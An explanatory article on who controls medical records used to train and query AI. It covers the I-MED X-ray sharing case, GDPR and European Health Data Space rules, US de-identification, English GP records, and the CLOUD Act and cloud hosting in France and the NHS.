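# Data sovereignty and decentralised storage for medical records used by AI

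## What does it mean to control a medical record that an AI uses?

Data sovereignty is the effective power to decide who may use data, for what purpose and under whose law. It is hard to achieve for medical records because several parties need the same record, and AI has increased the number of parties. Developers train AI systems on records, and doctors and patients give records to finished systems and ask questions about them. Decentralised storage is one proposed way to keep control. It spreads records over many machines, or lets each person or institution hold their own, so that no single operator has everything. Other approaches rely on access laws, on training methods that leave the records where they are, or on ways of processing records that prevent the computer's operator from reading them.

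### One X-ray, from the clinic to the model

A hypothetical chest X-ray, taken in 2021 at an I-MED clinic, can serve as an example. I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics and over six million procedures a year. Its dealings with an AI developer are unusually well documented because the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published what it had learned about them in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* in July 2025.

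A radiographer takes an image, a radiologist writes a report on it, and the referring doctor receives the result. The image file normally includes the patient's name, date of birth and ID number. Clinic staff with access to the imaging system can copy the record, and so can the referring practice. The image then goes into an archive. If the archive is on rented machines, the company that runs them can also copy the files, unless the clinic encrypted the files and kept the key to itself. Each backup gives a thief another place to steal the image from.

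Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, fewer than 30 million patient studies and a similar volume of reports. (A study is one complete imaging session and may hold several images.) I-MED did not tell the patients or ask their permission. Before sharing the records, it ran text recognition over them and hashed names, addresses, phone numbers and patient IDs, turning each into a scrambled string that is hard to reverse. It also moved dates by random amounts, merged unusual values into broad groups, and blacked out text in the images. The contract barred Annalise.ai from making anyone identifiable and from passing the data on, but the developer's engineers now had their own copy of the altered records.

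A very small number of the records that I-MED sent to Annalise.ai still contained personal information. Annalise.ai noticed these and reported them to I-MED. The regulator concluded that the risk of re-identification was low enough for the data to fall outside Australian privacy law, and closed its inquiries without action. However, its staff examined samples that the companies had supplied, never opened a formal investigation, and warned against reading the outcome as an endorsement.

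The finished tool can identify up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray and had reached a third of Australian radiologists, as well as clinics in Europe, the Middle East and the US, according to Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*. Suppose the patient comes back with a cough, and a radiologist runs a new X-ray through the tool alongside the old one. If the software runs on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company, that company can also copy the images, but nobody new can if it runs inside the clinic.

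No step in this chain removes anyone's copy of the X-ray. Everyone who could copy it on the first day can still do so after the AI has answered, and by then others can too.

### Four holders, one record

*Data sovereignty* (Hummel, Braun and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how writers use the term and found that its meaning varies a good deal and that claims come from agents "ranging from individuals to countries". For medical records, four kinds of holder matter: a person, an institution, a community and a state.

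The advocacy group MyData (2022) explicitly assigns sovereignty to the person rather than to the state or territory where the person lives. An institution such as a hospital physically holds the record and can write contracts about it. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024) base a community's claim on the inherent sovereignty that Indigenous peoples already held when they signed treaties with European colonisers. They object to treating these peoples as mere minorities within a nation-state. A state claims authority over data that people generate within its borders, as it does over most other things there.

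These claims can easily conflict. Suppose the patient belongs to an Indigenous people and would gladly let a university abroad train a model on the X-ray. The hospital refuses because it is negotiating to license its whole archive to a company. The people's council objects to both plans because either model could be used to make claims about the lungs of the entire people, even if no one is named. The health ministry orders the hospital to supply the image to a national research service and forbids sending it abroad. All four can appeal to data sovereignty.

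In the I-MED case, the institution decided, the state set the legal limit and checked afterwards, and the patients had no say. Communities had no say either, because the legal test was whether an *individual* was reasonably identifiable. "Sovereignty" therefore means little unless it is clear who has control and against whom. For example, a hospital that moves its records from a cloud company to its own servers takes control from that company, but its patients may gain nothing.

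*Sovereignty and Data Sharing*, by Hummel, Braun and colleagues, argues that sovereignty requires controllable ways of sharing data as well as privacy. By that standard, the patient who wants to help the foreign university but can't lacks full sovereignty, even though the X-ray never left the building.

### Why ownership is a poor guide

The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medical record ownership and access* cites surveys in which about half of patients believe they own their medical records, and notes that New Hampshire is the only US state whose law definitively gives patients ownership of the information. On *You Don't Own Me*, a podcast from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Michael Abramoff expected any patient to claim ownership, but said that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, "doesn't say that at all".

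The legal reasons go beyond an oversight in one statute. Legal ownership usually means being able to exclude others from something, sell or lease all or part of it, and enforce those rights against everyone, not only people who signed a contract. Liddell, Simon and Lucassen (2021), in *Patient data ownership*, show how badly health information fits this definition. An X-ray report depends on the radiologist's skill as much as on the patient's chest. The family history in the same file is about relatives. Height and weight are partly public. Deleting a name or linking the file to another database may also change whether the information is about an identifiable person, so what counts as the property would keep changing.

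Property rights in information, where they exist, mostly go to people other than the patient. Copyright in a doctor's notes covers the selection and arrangement, and belongs to the healthcare provider. The European database right goes to whoever took the initiative and the risk of investing in the database. It lasts 15 years and can be renewed with new investment. A patent goes to the inventor, even if patients' data made the invention possible.

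Courts have given patients little control over their medical data. In the English case *Source Informatics*, pharmacists had supplied anonymised prescription data to a company. The Court of Appeal found no breach of confidence and held that the patient had "no proprietorial claim" to the prescription form or the information on it. In *Dinerstein v Google*, a patient sued after the University of Chicago Medical Center shared de-identified records with Google for machine-learning research. The federal district court dismissed the claims because the patient identified no statute creating a property interest and showed no harm that the court would recognise. Liddell and colleagues note that English judges have been reluctant to treat information as property but have not ruled it out, and that *Dinerstein* left the general question open.

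One could argue that the law should make patients the owners of their data. Eric Topol, a prominent American physician, has called such ownership a civil right. Liddell and colleagues doubt that ownership would give patients more self-determination or a meaningful role in the data economy. People can sign away property they own. The genetic testing company 23andMe reportedly had a "Waiver of Property Rights" in its terms of service in 2018. A patient who accepted such a clause for a medical record could end up with less control than before.

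Patients usually have rights over a record, and those rights apply no matter whose server stores it. For example, under the European Health Data Space, a regulation that the European Union will apply in stages from March 2027, patients will be able to see their electronic records free of charge, download a copy, request corrections, add information marked as their own, and have the record sent to another provider. They will not be able to alter what a clinician wrote. These rights also do not include a veto over AI training, which falls under separate rules on permits and opt-outs.

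### Who decides, and when a record stops being personal

In European and UK data protection law, control depends on who makes the decisions. Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the British version of the EU's GDPR, a *controller* is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. The hospital that keeps the X-ray is a controller. A cloud company that stores it on the hospital's instructions is a processor, and so is an AI supplier that only runs the hospital's queries. If that supplier uses the X-rays to improve its own product, it has chosen its own purpose and will generally count as a controller for that use.

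All this applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. This includes *pseudonymised* data, whose direct identifiers have been replaced but which can still be linked to a person using additional information. It excludes *anonymous* data, in which no person is identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to anonymise records.

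Whether data from a medical record is anonymous depends on who holds it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, opened its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. One example in the draft is close to the I-MED case. A hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, which decides what to use them for. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, and whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute itself could find out. The same file can therefore be personal data for the hospital, which can compare it with the original records, and anonymous for the institute.

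This has limits. Data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor, so a hospital can't make records anonymous by giving its own contractor copies with the identifiers removed. And in *EDPS v SRB* the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting personal data directly from people must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. On that reasoning, a European clinic in I-MED's place would probably have had to tell patients about the AI developer, at least if it already planned the transfer when it took the scans.

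The EDPB proposes that data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one individual's record, link it to other data about the same individual, or infer things about the individual from it. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. The board also warns that re-identification succeeds more often against record-level data with many dimensions and high resolution. A CT scan is a clear example of such data.

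Why a record is used matters as well as who uses it. The European regulation defines *primary use* as processing to provide healthcare to the person whom the data concern, along with related administration such as reimbursement. *Secondary use* is processing for other purposes on the regulation's list, including research and AI training. The distinction depends on the purpose, whatever the technology. Running a patient's new X-ray through an AI tool to make a diagnosis is primary use, while training the next version of the tool on the same image is secondary use.

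### What training does with a record

A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. For example, it can take an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and output a probability that a lung has collapsed. *Training* means adjusting the weights, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that the training set for the Annalise.ai tool contained more than 800,000 images.

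A toy model with a single weight shows how training changes a model. The model multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 0.3. One record has the input 2 and the correct answer 1. The model outputs 0.6, so the squared error is 0.16. The *gradient* is the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes, here 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. Because the gradient is negative, raising the weight slightly will reduce the error. Training moves the weight a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.46, and the model now outputs 0.92. A real model may have millions or billions of weights, with one number in the gradient for each, and training repeats the step over many batches of records.

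The gradient depends on the record. If the input had been 3, with the same correct answer, the gradient would have been −0.6. It therefore matters who sees the gradients. In federated learning, which trains one model across several hospitals that keep their records, gradients may be what each hospital sends out. Deleting the X-ray after training also doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Models can retain details of individual records, which researchers call *memorisation*, though the weights don't contain the image as a file.

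*Querying* means giving a finished model a record and a question and getting an answer. Unlike training, this doesn't change the model's weights, so the record leaves no trace in the model. But whoever operates the model may receive the full record, often with the patient's name still on it, whereas I-MED at least tried to remove names before training. An operator that keeps the queries can also train on them later.

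### Whom a patient might want to guard against

A safeguard that stops one party may do nothing about another. Encryption with a key that only the hospital holds shuts out the storage company, for instance, but has no effect on a developer to whom the hospital sends readable copies. Six parties matter for the X-ray:

- Outside attackers can steal the record from anyone who has a copy, or lock the hospital out of it, as a ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) did when it shut down computers across the country.
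- The host of the storage runs the machines. Its contract may forbid it to look, which is different from its being unable to.
- The AI developer receives records for training, for querying or for both. London's Royal Free Hospital gave Google's subsidiary DeepMind access to 1.6 million records for an app to detect acute kidney injury.
- Other hospitals and clinicians may see more than the patient wants them to, such as psychiatric notes during a visit about a knee. Under Articles 8 and 9 of the European regulation, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) reprints, patients will be able to hide all or part of a record from providers, who will not see that they have done so. Patients will also be able to find out who opened the record, and when, for at least three years after each access.
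- Governments, the patient's own or a foreign one, can order a hospital or a storage company to hand records over.
- Later users of the model never had the record, but may try to draw details of it out of the weights or the answers. If the developer publishes the weights, these users could be anyone: the US telecommunications agency NTIA describes openly released models as ones whose weights the public can download from the internet. The developer has no practical way of recalling those copies.

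## Who may decide that a patient's record can be used to train an AI?

Who may decide depends on where the record is and how the developer gets it. In the EU, a hospital can decide within the limits of data protection law, and from 2029 a national authority will be able to decide as well. In the US, a hospital or insurer can remove the identifiers from a record and share it without asking the patient. In England, the GP practice decides first about a GP record, but the government can override it. Patients can often refuse, but usually nobody has to ask them first.

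| Route | Who decides | What the patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a hospital and a developer under the GDPR | The hospital, as controller | Say no if the hospital relies on consent; otherwise usually object |
| European Health Data Space, from March 2029 | A national health data access body | Opt out of future permits |
| De-identified records in the US | The hospital, insurer or other holder | Nothing under HIPAA |
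| GP records in England | The GP practice, unless the law obliges it to share | Register an opt-out, which has exceptions |

### Two justifications under the GDPR

A controller that wants to train an AI on personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6 of the GDPR. The six bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the controller's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them. A public university hospital would probably rely on its public task, and a company on its legitimate interests.

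Health data needs a second justification, because Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover healthcare, public health, substantial public interest and scientific research, and these generally depend on an EU or national law that permits the processing and sets safeguards. A company can therefore have a legitimate interest in building better X-ray software but no right to use the scans, because no law allows it to rely on the research exception.

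Relying on consent is often difficult. The patient must give it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and can withdraw it at any time. A hospital that wanted to use twenty years of X-rays would have to track down people it last saw as children. Patients waiting for treatment may not feel free to refuse. Under the research exception, the hospital does not need consent, but the decision then belongs to the hospital and the legislature that wrote the exception.

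### How the European Health Data Space will work

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) adds a route in which a public authority decides. For example, the authority could decide whether a French company may train a chest X-ray model on scans from a private imaging network. *Understanding the European Health Data Space* (Raj, 2026) explains that the EHDS builds on the GDPR and does not replace it.

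The network can't simply refuse, because public and private holders of health data must supply the data when a *health data access body*, an authority that each member state designates, requests it under a permit. The duty covers health records, registries, genetic data, and data from medical devices and wellness apps. Individual researchers and microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) are exempt, so the duty may not apply to a small doctor's practice unless its government extends it to such firms. Trade secrets don't exempt a holder, who can point them out, but the access body decides how to protect them and refuses access only if a serious risk remains that it can't adequately address.

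This takes a good deal of power away from institutions. I-MED chose to give its X-rays to its own joint venture, but a comparable European network would also have to supply the same scans to its partner's competitor if the competitor had a permit.

To get one, the company files an application with an access body. A single application is enough even if the scans are in several countries, though each country's authority decides about its own data. The European Union's regulation lists the acceptable purposes, and one of them is "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms, including in medical devices". This comes under scientific research that contributes to public health or to high standards of care, and it is open to companies. The applicant must also show that:

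- it needs the data it is asking for, and no more;
- it has the expertise and the security to handle them;
- it has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR;
- anonymous data would not do, if it wants pseudonymised data.

Whatever an applicant shows, the regulation forbids using the data to set insurance premiums, make decisions about job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. It also forbids decisions that harm a *group* of people on the basis of their health data, which goes further than the test in the I-MED case of whether individuals could be identified.

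The requirement to ask for no more data than necessary will be hard to apply to AI. An official may have to judge whether a million X-rays is too many, but the developer knows far more about its method. *Workshop on gaps and future needs for successful implementation* (Drakvik, Franki and Peltola, 2026) reports that participants raised this problem at a Brussels meeting in May 2026. Belgium's representative added that applicants struggle to estimate how much computing power they will need, which makes it difficult to set predictable fees.

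The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The imaging network then has three months to deliver the scans, and the access body normally has another two to make them available. That adds up to eight months, or fourteen if the access body uses both three-month extensions the regulation allows. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more.

Hospitals can regain some influence by becoming *trusted health data holders*. A trusted holder assesses applications for its own data and proposes a decision, which the access body can overrule. The holder can also provide access on its own secure system.

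### Inside a secure processing environment

The company's staff work on the scans in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system from which they can take only checked, non-personal results. The company never receives the scan files on its own computers. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that prepares guidance for the EHDS, describes the routine in its *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025). Only people named in the permit can log in, and they need a second proof of identity besides a password. They work with approved software and have no administrator rights, and the system logs what they do. Mobile phones, video calls and screen recording are forbidden in or around the environment.

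The scans in the environment will usually be pseudonymised rather than anonymous. TEHDAS2 points out that data kept in a controlled place need less blurring or grouping than data released for download, so researchers get more detail. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

Formally, the company is the controller for its analysis and the access body is its processor. This is odd because a processor normally follows the controller's instructions, but here the processor issues the permit and enforces the rules where the analysis takes place. The company is responsible for how it analyses the scans but can't change the conditions it works under.

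How well the safeguards will work is still uncertain. In *From regulation to realisation* (2026), Tauscher, Kari and Gersch designed a secure environment and checked it against scenarios modelled on the EHDS. The design did well on legal duties that match a step software can enforce, such as isolating a workspace. Enforcing the conditions of a permit and keeping a complete audit trail remained open problems. Enforcing permit conditions matters a lot for AI, because software can block a download fairly easily but can't easily detect whether a training run serves the permitted purpose or a different product that the company also has in mind.

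### Can the trained model leave?

A company that trains a model in a secure environment will want to take the weights out and sell the product. Under the regulation's export rule, which doesn't mention models, users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each request first.

Lawmakers probably expected at least some models to leave the environment where they are trained. They made AI training a permitted purpose, including for medical devices, and a model that could never leave would be of little use in a clinic. They also required access bodies to report how many AI applications developers have built with EHDS data. In *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*, Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026) also expect the regulation to speed up medical AI, though they note that training must happen inside the environment.

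TEHDAS2's guideline, which isn't binding, describes permitted exports as anonymised, aggregate results in statistical format. A trained model, which is a file with millions of weights, doesn't obviously fit that description. It is also much harder to check than a table, where an official can look for cells that describe only two or three patients. Weights can't be inspected this way, so the official would have to test whether someone could extract a patient's details from the model or work out that a patient's scan was in the training data.

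At the Brussels workshop, Pauline Cohen of the French Health Data Hub presented SHAIPED, a project on developing AI-based medical devices within the EHDS. The project had found that procedures for exporting models were underdeveloped, and it called for common procedures with a risk assessment for each export. Other participants warned that models might reveal data about identifiable people. The most likely reading of the EHDS rules is that a model may be exported if the access body is satisfied that it is anonymous. Europe has no agreed procedure for establishing anonymity, and a cautious authority could block the export of a useful model for years.

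### What the opt-out covers

Under the EHDS, patients will be able to opt out of secondary use of their data at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, stress that data are available for secondary use unless the patient opts out, and that each state chooses how people register a refusal.

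The right has several gaps:

- It works only for the future. If an access body issued a ten-year permit on Monday and the patient opts out on Tuesday, the company can go on using the patient's X-ray for the life of the permit.
- It applies only where someone can identify the patient in the dataset. A holder that no longer needs to know who the patients are doesn't have to keep identifying details just to honour opt-outs.
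- It doesn't travel. A Belgian who opts out at home and breaks a leg in Austria would have to opt out there too, because a refusal covers data held in the country that provided the care.
- States can override it by law for public health bodies and others with public tasks in that field. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the data must be unavailable by other means in good time. A company training a product for its own purposes would not qualify.

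A larger gap is that the EHDS does not affect access that public or private bodies arrange by contract, according to the text that EU Monitor reprints. A European hospital could therefore make a deal like I-MED's directly with a developer, under the GDPR alone, and an EHDS opt-out would not stop it. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues write that companies which have used anonymised European data will now have to get a permit, pay fees and use a secure environment. That seems too broad, since these requirements apply only to data obtained through the EHDS.

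Patients will at least be able to find out more than I-MED's patients could. Access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them, and permits and refusals within 30 working days. They must also publish who received access to which datasets, for what purpose, and what resulted.

### Dates and unfinished rules

The EHDS entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use will apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data, research cohorts and data on social circumstances follow on 26 March 2031. *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), from DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department, sets out this timetable. Developers will be able to apply for images in health records, such as the X-ray, from 2029, but the patient's new right to see and download those images through the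 EHDS starts in 2031.

Non-EU countries can join the system for secondary use from 2035, but only if they offer European researchers equivalent access. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues think the US is unlikely to qualify soon, but an American company could set up a European subsidiary and apply through it.

Much of the detail depends on *implementing acts*, binding rules the Commission adopts to put a regulation into practice. DG SANTE lists nine key acts due by 26 March 2027, and five of them concern secondary use: application templates, secure environments, the cross-border network HealthData@EU, dataset descriptions and a data quality label. The Commission had published drafts of at least two of these by late 2026. It consulted on dataset descriptions in April and May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum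 metadata elements* (2026), and on HealthData@EU in September, according to the Norwegian legal register Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

The act on secure environments matters most for AI training because it could settle how models can be taken out of those environments. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) is non-binding, and TEHDAS2 intends it as material for the Commission.

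Other parts of the system are further along. In April the Commission adopted rules for the board that will coordinate national authorities (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771*, 2026). In the autumn it addressed the exchange of records for patients' own care. *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) reports on how patients and doctors will prove their identity, and *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (Redacción Médica, 2026) on how countries will share clinical data. Neither measure determines who may use patients' records to train an AI.

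### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they train AI on personal data. It would also add an Article 9 exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training, if the developer tries to keep such data out. The developer would also have to remove any it finds, unless removal would take disproportionate effort.

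Those conditions suit a company that trains a chatbot on web text that happens to mention people's illnesses, but they are of little use to a developer that sets out to train on health data, such as a hospital's X-rays.

The proposed definition of personal data would have mattered more for medical records. The Commission, drawing on the *EDPS v SRB* ruling, wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. A developer that received pseudonymised scans without the key could more easily have argued that it needed neither an Article 6 basis nor an Article 9 exception. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed this definition from its version. Negotiations on the GDPR amendments continue, and the existing rules apply in the meantime.

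### The United States: remove the identifiers, then share

Under American law, the rules for using a medical record depend first on who holds it. HIPAA applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that bill or carry out similar transactions electronically. It also applies to their *business associates*, the contractors that handle patient information for them. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a company that gets a record directly from the patient, such as the maker of a consumer chatbot.

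A hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from a review board if the project is research, before it lets a developer train an AI on identifiable records. It needs neither once it has de-identified the records.

Under *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the level of a state, and every date linked to the patient except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under *Expert Determination*, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification by the expected recipient is very small, and documents the supporting methods and results. This method can keep more detail, such as the interval between two scans, but it depends on the expert's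 judgement.

In the US, I-MED would probably have needed an expert to determine that its records were de-identified, because it hashed names and shifted dates. Safe Harbor doesn't allow codes derived from identifiers or dates more exact than the year.

HIPAA no longer applies to records once they are de-identified. The hospital can give or sell them for AI training, and the patient has no right under HIPAA to be told or to opt out. This is faster and cheaper than using the EHDS, which requires a permit. But the developer gets its own copy of the records, and no authority has asked whether the purpose is good. State laws and contracts may add limits.

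### England: the GP as gatekeeper

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same two-part test for health data. Unlike many countries, England spreads control across GP practices, each of which is a controller of its patients' records. These records often go back decades and are among the health service's most complete. A developer or national body that wants them must normally persuade thousands of practices, but if the health secretary uses legal powers to direct a national collection, practices must supply the data.

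In 2025, NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model that researchers were training on de-identified records of about 57 million people, after GP leaders objected. Practices had supplied data for research on COVID-19, and the GP leaders said nobody had properly consulted them about using the data to train a general model. Patients had little say in either decision. The national opt-out generally doesn't cover data that no longer identify anyone.

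The Single Patient Record in the 2026 Health Bill would bring together information that GPs, hospitals and other services now hold separately. Its main purpose is to support care, for example by letting a hospital doctor see what a GP has recorded. For AI training, much depends on who becomes controller of the combined record. If a national body does, it could decide on secondary uses without seeking each practice's agreement, and GPs would lose much of the leverage they had over Foresight. If practices remain joint controllers with real influence over those decisions, the change would be smaller. Either way, a single collection would be more useful to developers than thousands of separate ones, and more tempting to anyone who wants to extend its use.

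### Opt-out or consent?

The best argument for an opt-out is that it produces more complete data. People who answer a consent request may differ from people who don't, and a model trained only on the first group may work less well for the second. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority. If 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority give consent, the training set has 760 people and the minority's share falls from 10% to about 5%. If patients are included by default, and 5% of the majority and 10% of the minority opt out, 945 people remain and the minority's share is about 9.5%.

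That advantage lasts only while few people opt out. In 2021 the NHS planned to collect GP records from across England for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed the scheme indefinitely. By the following year roughly one patient in twenty had registered a national opt-out. Losing five per cent of patients may not damage a dataset much, but the speed of the change is worrying for anyone who relies on the data. Drakvik and colleagues report that VALO, a Nordic project preparing for the EHDS, warned that even a rumour about a controversial company gaining access could lead large populations to opt out.

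The argument for consent is that silence is weak evidence of what someone wants. Many patients will never hear about the opt-out, and some who do will struggle with the form. Asking first respects their right to decide, and may build trust that helps a project when something goes wrong. But consent can mean fairly little. A patient who ticks a box for "research, including AI" in 2026 can't know what models a developer will train on the record in 2035. Asking again for every project would be more meaningful, but many people would stop answering.

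Consent seems the better choice for small projects with sensitive data and a known recipient, where asking patients is practical. For national datasets, an opt-out is easier to defend if people know about it and can refuse particular users or purposes without withdrawing from everything. VALO recommended making the opt-out as fine-grained as possible, so that patients boycotting one company wouldn't also withhold their data from university cancer research. It also suggested considering a parallel system of consent. The EHDS allows states to offer finer choices but doesn't require it.

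## Does storing records inside a country keep them under that country's control?

Storing records inside a country isn't enough to keep them under its control, because a foreign company may run the servers and have to obey its own government. Control depends on where the servers are (*data residency*), whose law binds the company that runs them, and who holds the keys that decrypt the files. For example, a French hospital can store its records near Paris on servers run by an American company and keep the keys in its own building.

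### An American order for a French X-ray

Suppose the hospital keeps its chest X-rays on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in a French data centre, and Microsoft manages the encryption keys. An American prosecutor investigating one of the patients for insurance fraud persuades a US judge that the X-rays are probably evidence of a crime, and serves a warrant on Microsoft in the United States.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, communication and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to produce emails stored in Dublin and won in a federal appeals court. A US warrant served on Microsoft can therefore cover medical scans held by its European subsidiary if Microsoft can retrieve them.

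Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which one state can ask another to collect evidence. The GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad still apply, but they are narrow. Microsoft could therefore face contempt proceedings for refusing a US order, or a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for complying. A British hospital has less protection because the UK dropped Article 48 from its version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

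Microsoft can challenge the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order if the customer is not American and does not live in the US. The provider must also show that disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data access agreement with the US. Britain has had one since 2022. The EU began negotiating one in 2019. Until it has one, a provider challenging a warrant for a French hospital's records must rely on *comity*, the older principle by which American courts weigh another country's interests. A judge can also forbid Microsoft from telling the hospital about the warrant.

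Microsoft says it would contest American demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. But its French legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a Senate inquiry in 2025, "If we are compelled, we provide the data", according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. Carniaux could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities, but said this had never happened. A warrant has to specify what it seeks, so it is poorly suited to collecting a whole country's records. US intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and it is much harder for outsiders to see how those powers are used.

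### What changes if only the hospital holds the keys

Suppose the hospital encrypts each scan on its own machines before uploading it. Microsoft can still comply with the warrant, but the prosecutor gets unreadable files, along with account details such as login times. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores. To see the X-ray, the prosecutor would normally have to ask the French authorities for help, so the decision would return to France.

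Encryption keeps records under a hospital's control only if the provider cannot use the key. Many products sold as "customer-managed keys" store the key in the provider's vault, where the provider's software uses it on the customer's behalf. The hospital can withdraw the key, but until it does, the provider's systems can decrypt the files. If the hospital keeps the key elsewhere and loses its only copy, it can no longer read the archive.

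AI weakens this defence. Properly encrypted pixels look like random noise, so an ordinary model can't find a collapsed lung in them. To use Azure's chips, the hospital must let a machine that Microsoft runs decrypt the scans. The scans are then readable in the machine's memory, briefly if the model is answering one question and perhaps for weeks if it is training. It is unclear how far a US court could make a provider copy them during that time, but encryption would no longer prevent the copying. *Trusted execution environments*, parts of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading the data inside, are one attempt to solve this problem.

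At a French parliamentary inquiry in March 2026, the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked the interim director of the national health data platform, Laurent Vilbœuf, whether records on Azure stayed encrypted during processing. Vilbœuf had explained that the platform encrypted stored data and data in transit, but he could not answer this question and promised to check, according to the transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026).

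### France's long move away from Microsoft

The French platform gives researchers access to health data, including insurance claims that cover most of the population. The government put the platform on Microsoft Azure in 2019 without a competitive tender, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. The data protection authority, the CNIL, then refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset because of the reach of American law. The government promised in 2020 to leave Microsoft but did not (Guardans, 2026, *Are We Ready?*). A law of May 2024 required sovereign hosting, but the decree needed to apply it was more than a year overdue by February 2026.

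The CNIL allowed the European Medicines Agency to study how common various diseases are, using French records that Microsoft's Irish subsidiary hosted in French data centres. Privacy groups, a doctors' union and others challenged the authorisation before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. In *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres* (March 2026), the court accepted that American authorities might demand the records through the subsidiary's parent company. It nevertheless upheld the three-year authorisation because French bodies pseudonymised the records, limited how long they kept the raw data, and checked exports and user activity. The 2024 law did not help the claimants because the decree had not yet been issued.

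The court's reasoning is stronger for individual patients than for the dataset as a whole. Removing names makes it harder to learn about any one person, but Chatelain pointed out that large health datasets are also valuable for training algorithms. Pseudonymised records can work very well for that.

By then the platform was already looking for a new host. Its new director, Hela Ghariani, told the inquiry in April that eight cloud providers had made offers but none met all of the platform's more than 350 technical requirements, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026). The platform judged that it could work around the missing features. In a press release on 23 April, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen the French company Scaleway.

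The first stage, a copy of the main insurance claims database on Scaleway's machines, is due between late 2026 and early 2027. It still needs a security audit and the CNIL's authorisation. Azure will run alongside it for 12 to 18 months because more than 250 projects depend on the old system.

French certification treats storage location and legal jurisdiction separately. Companies that host health data need a certificate called HDS, which requires storage in the European Economic Area but not immunity from foreign law, according to Mondaq. A stricter certificate, SecNumCloud, requires that immunity and limits foreign ownership. Scaleway held HDS and was still working towards SecNumCloud when the platform selected it.

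According to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026), the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in November 2026 that sovereignty over hospitals' own data warehouses was still incomplete after €75 million of public spending.

### Palantir and the NHS

England's Federated Data Platform connects the separate records of hospital trusts and regional health bodies, mainly for planning and running services. In 2023, NHS England gave Palantir, an American data analytics company, a contract for the platform worth up to £330 million over seven years.

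Ali (2026), a trainee GP, argues in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that American authorities could use the CLOUD Act to compel Palantir to hand over NHS data. Ali also objects to the company's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. NHS England had said that GP records would enter local versions of the platform only if practices agreed, but the health charity Medact reports that some regional analysts say they were told to load them without explicit consent.

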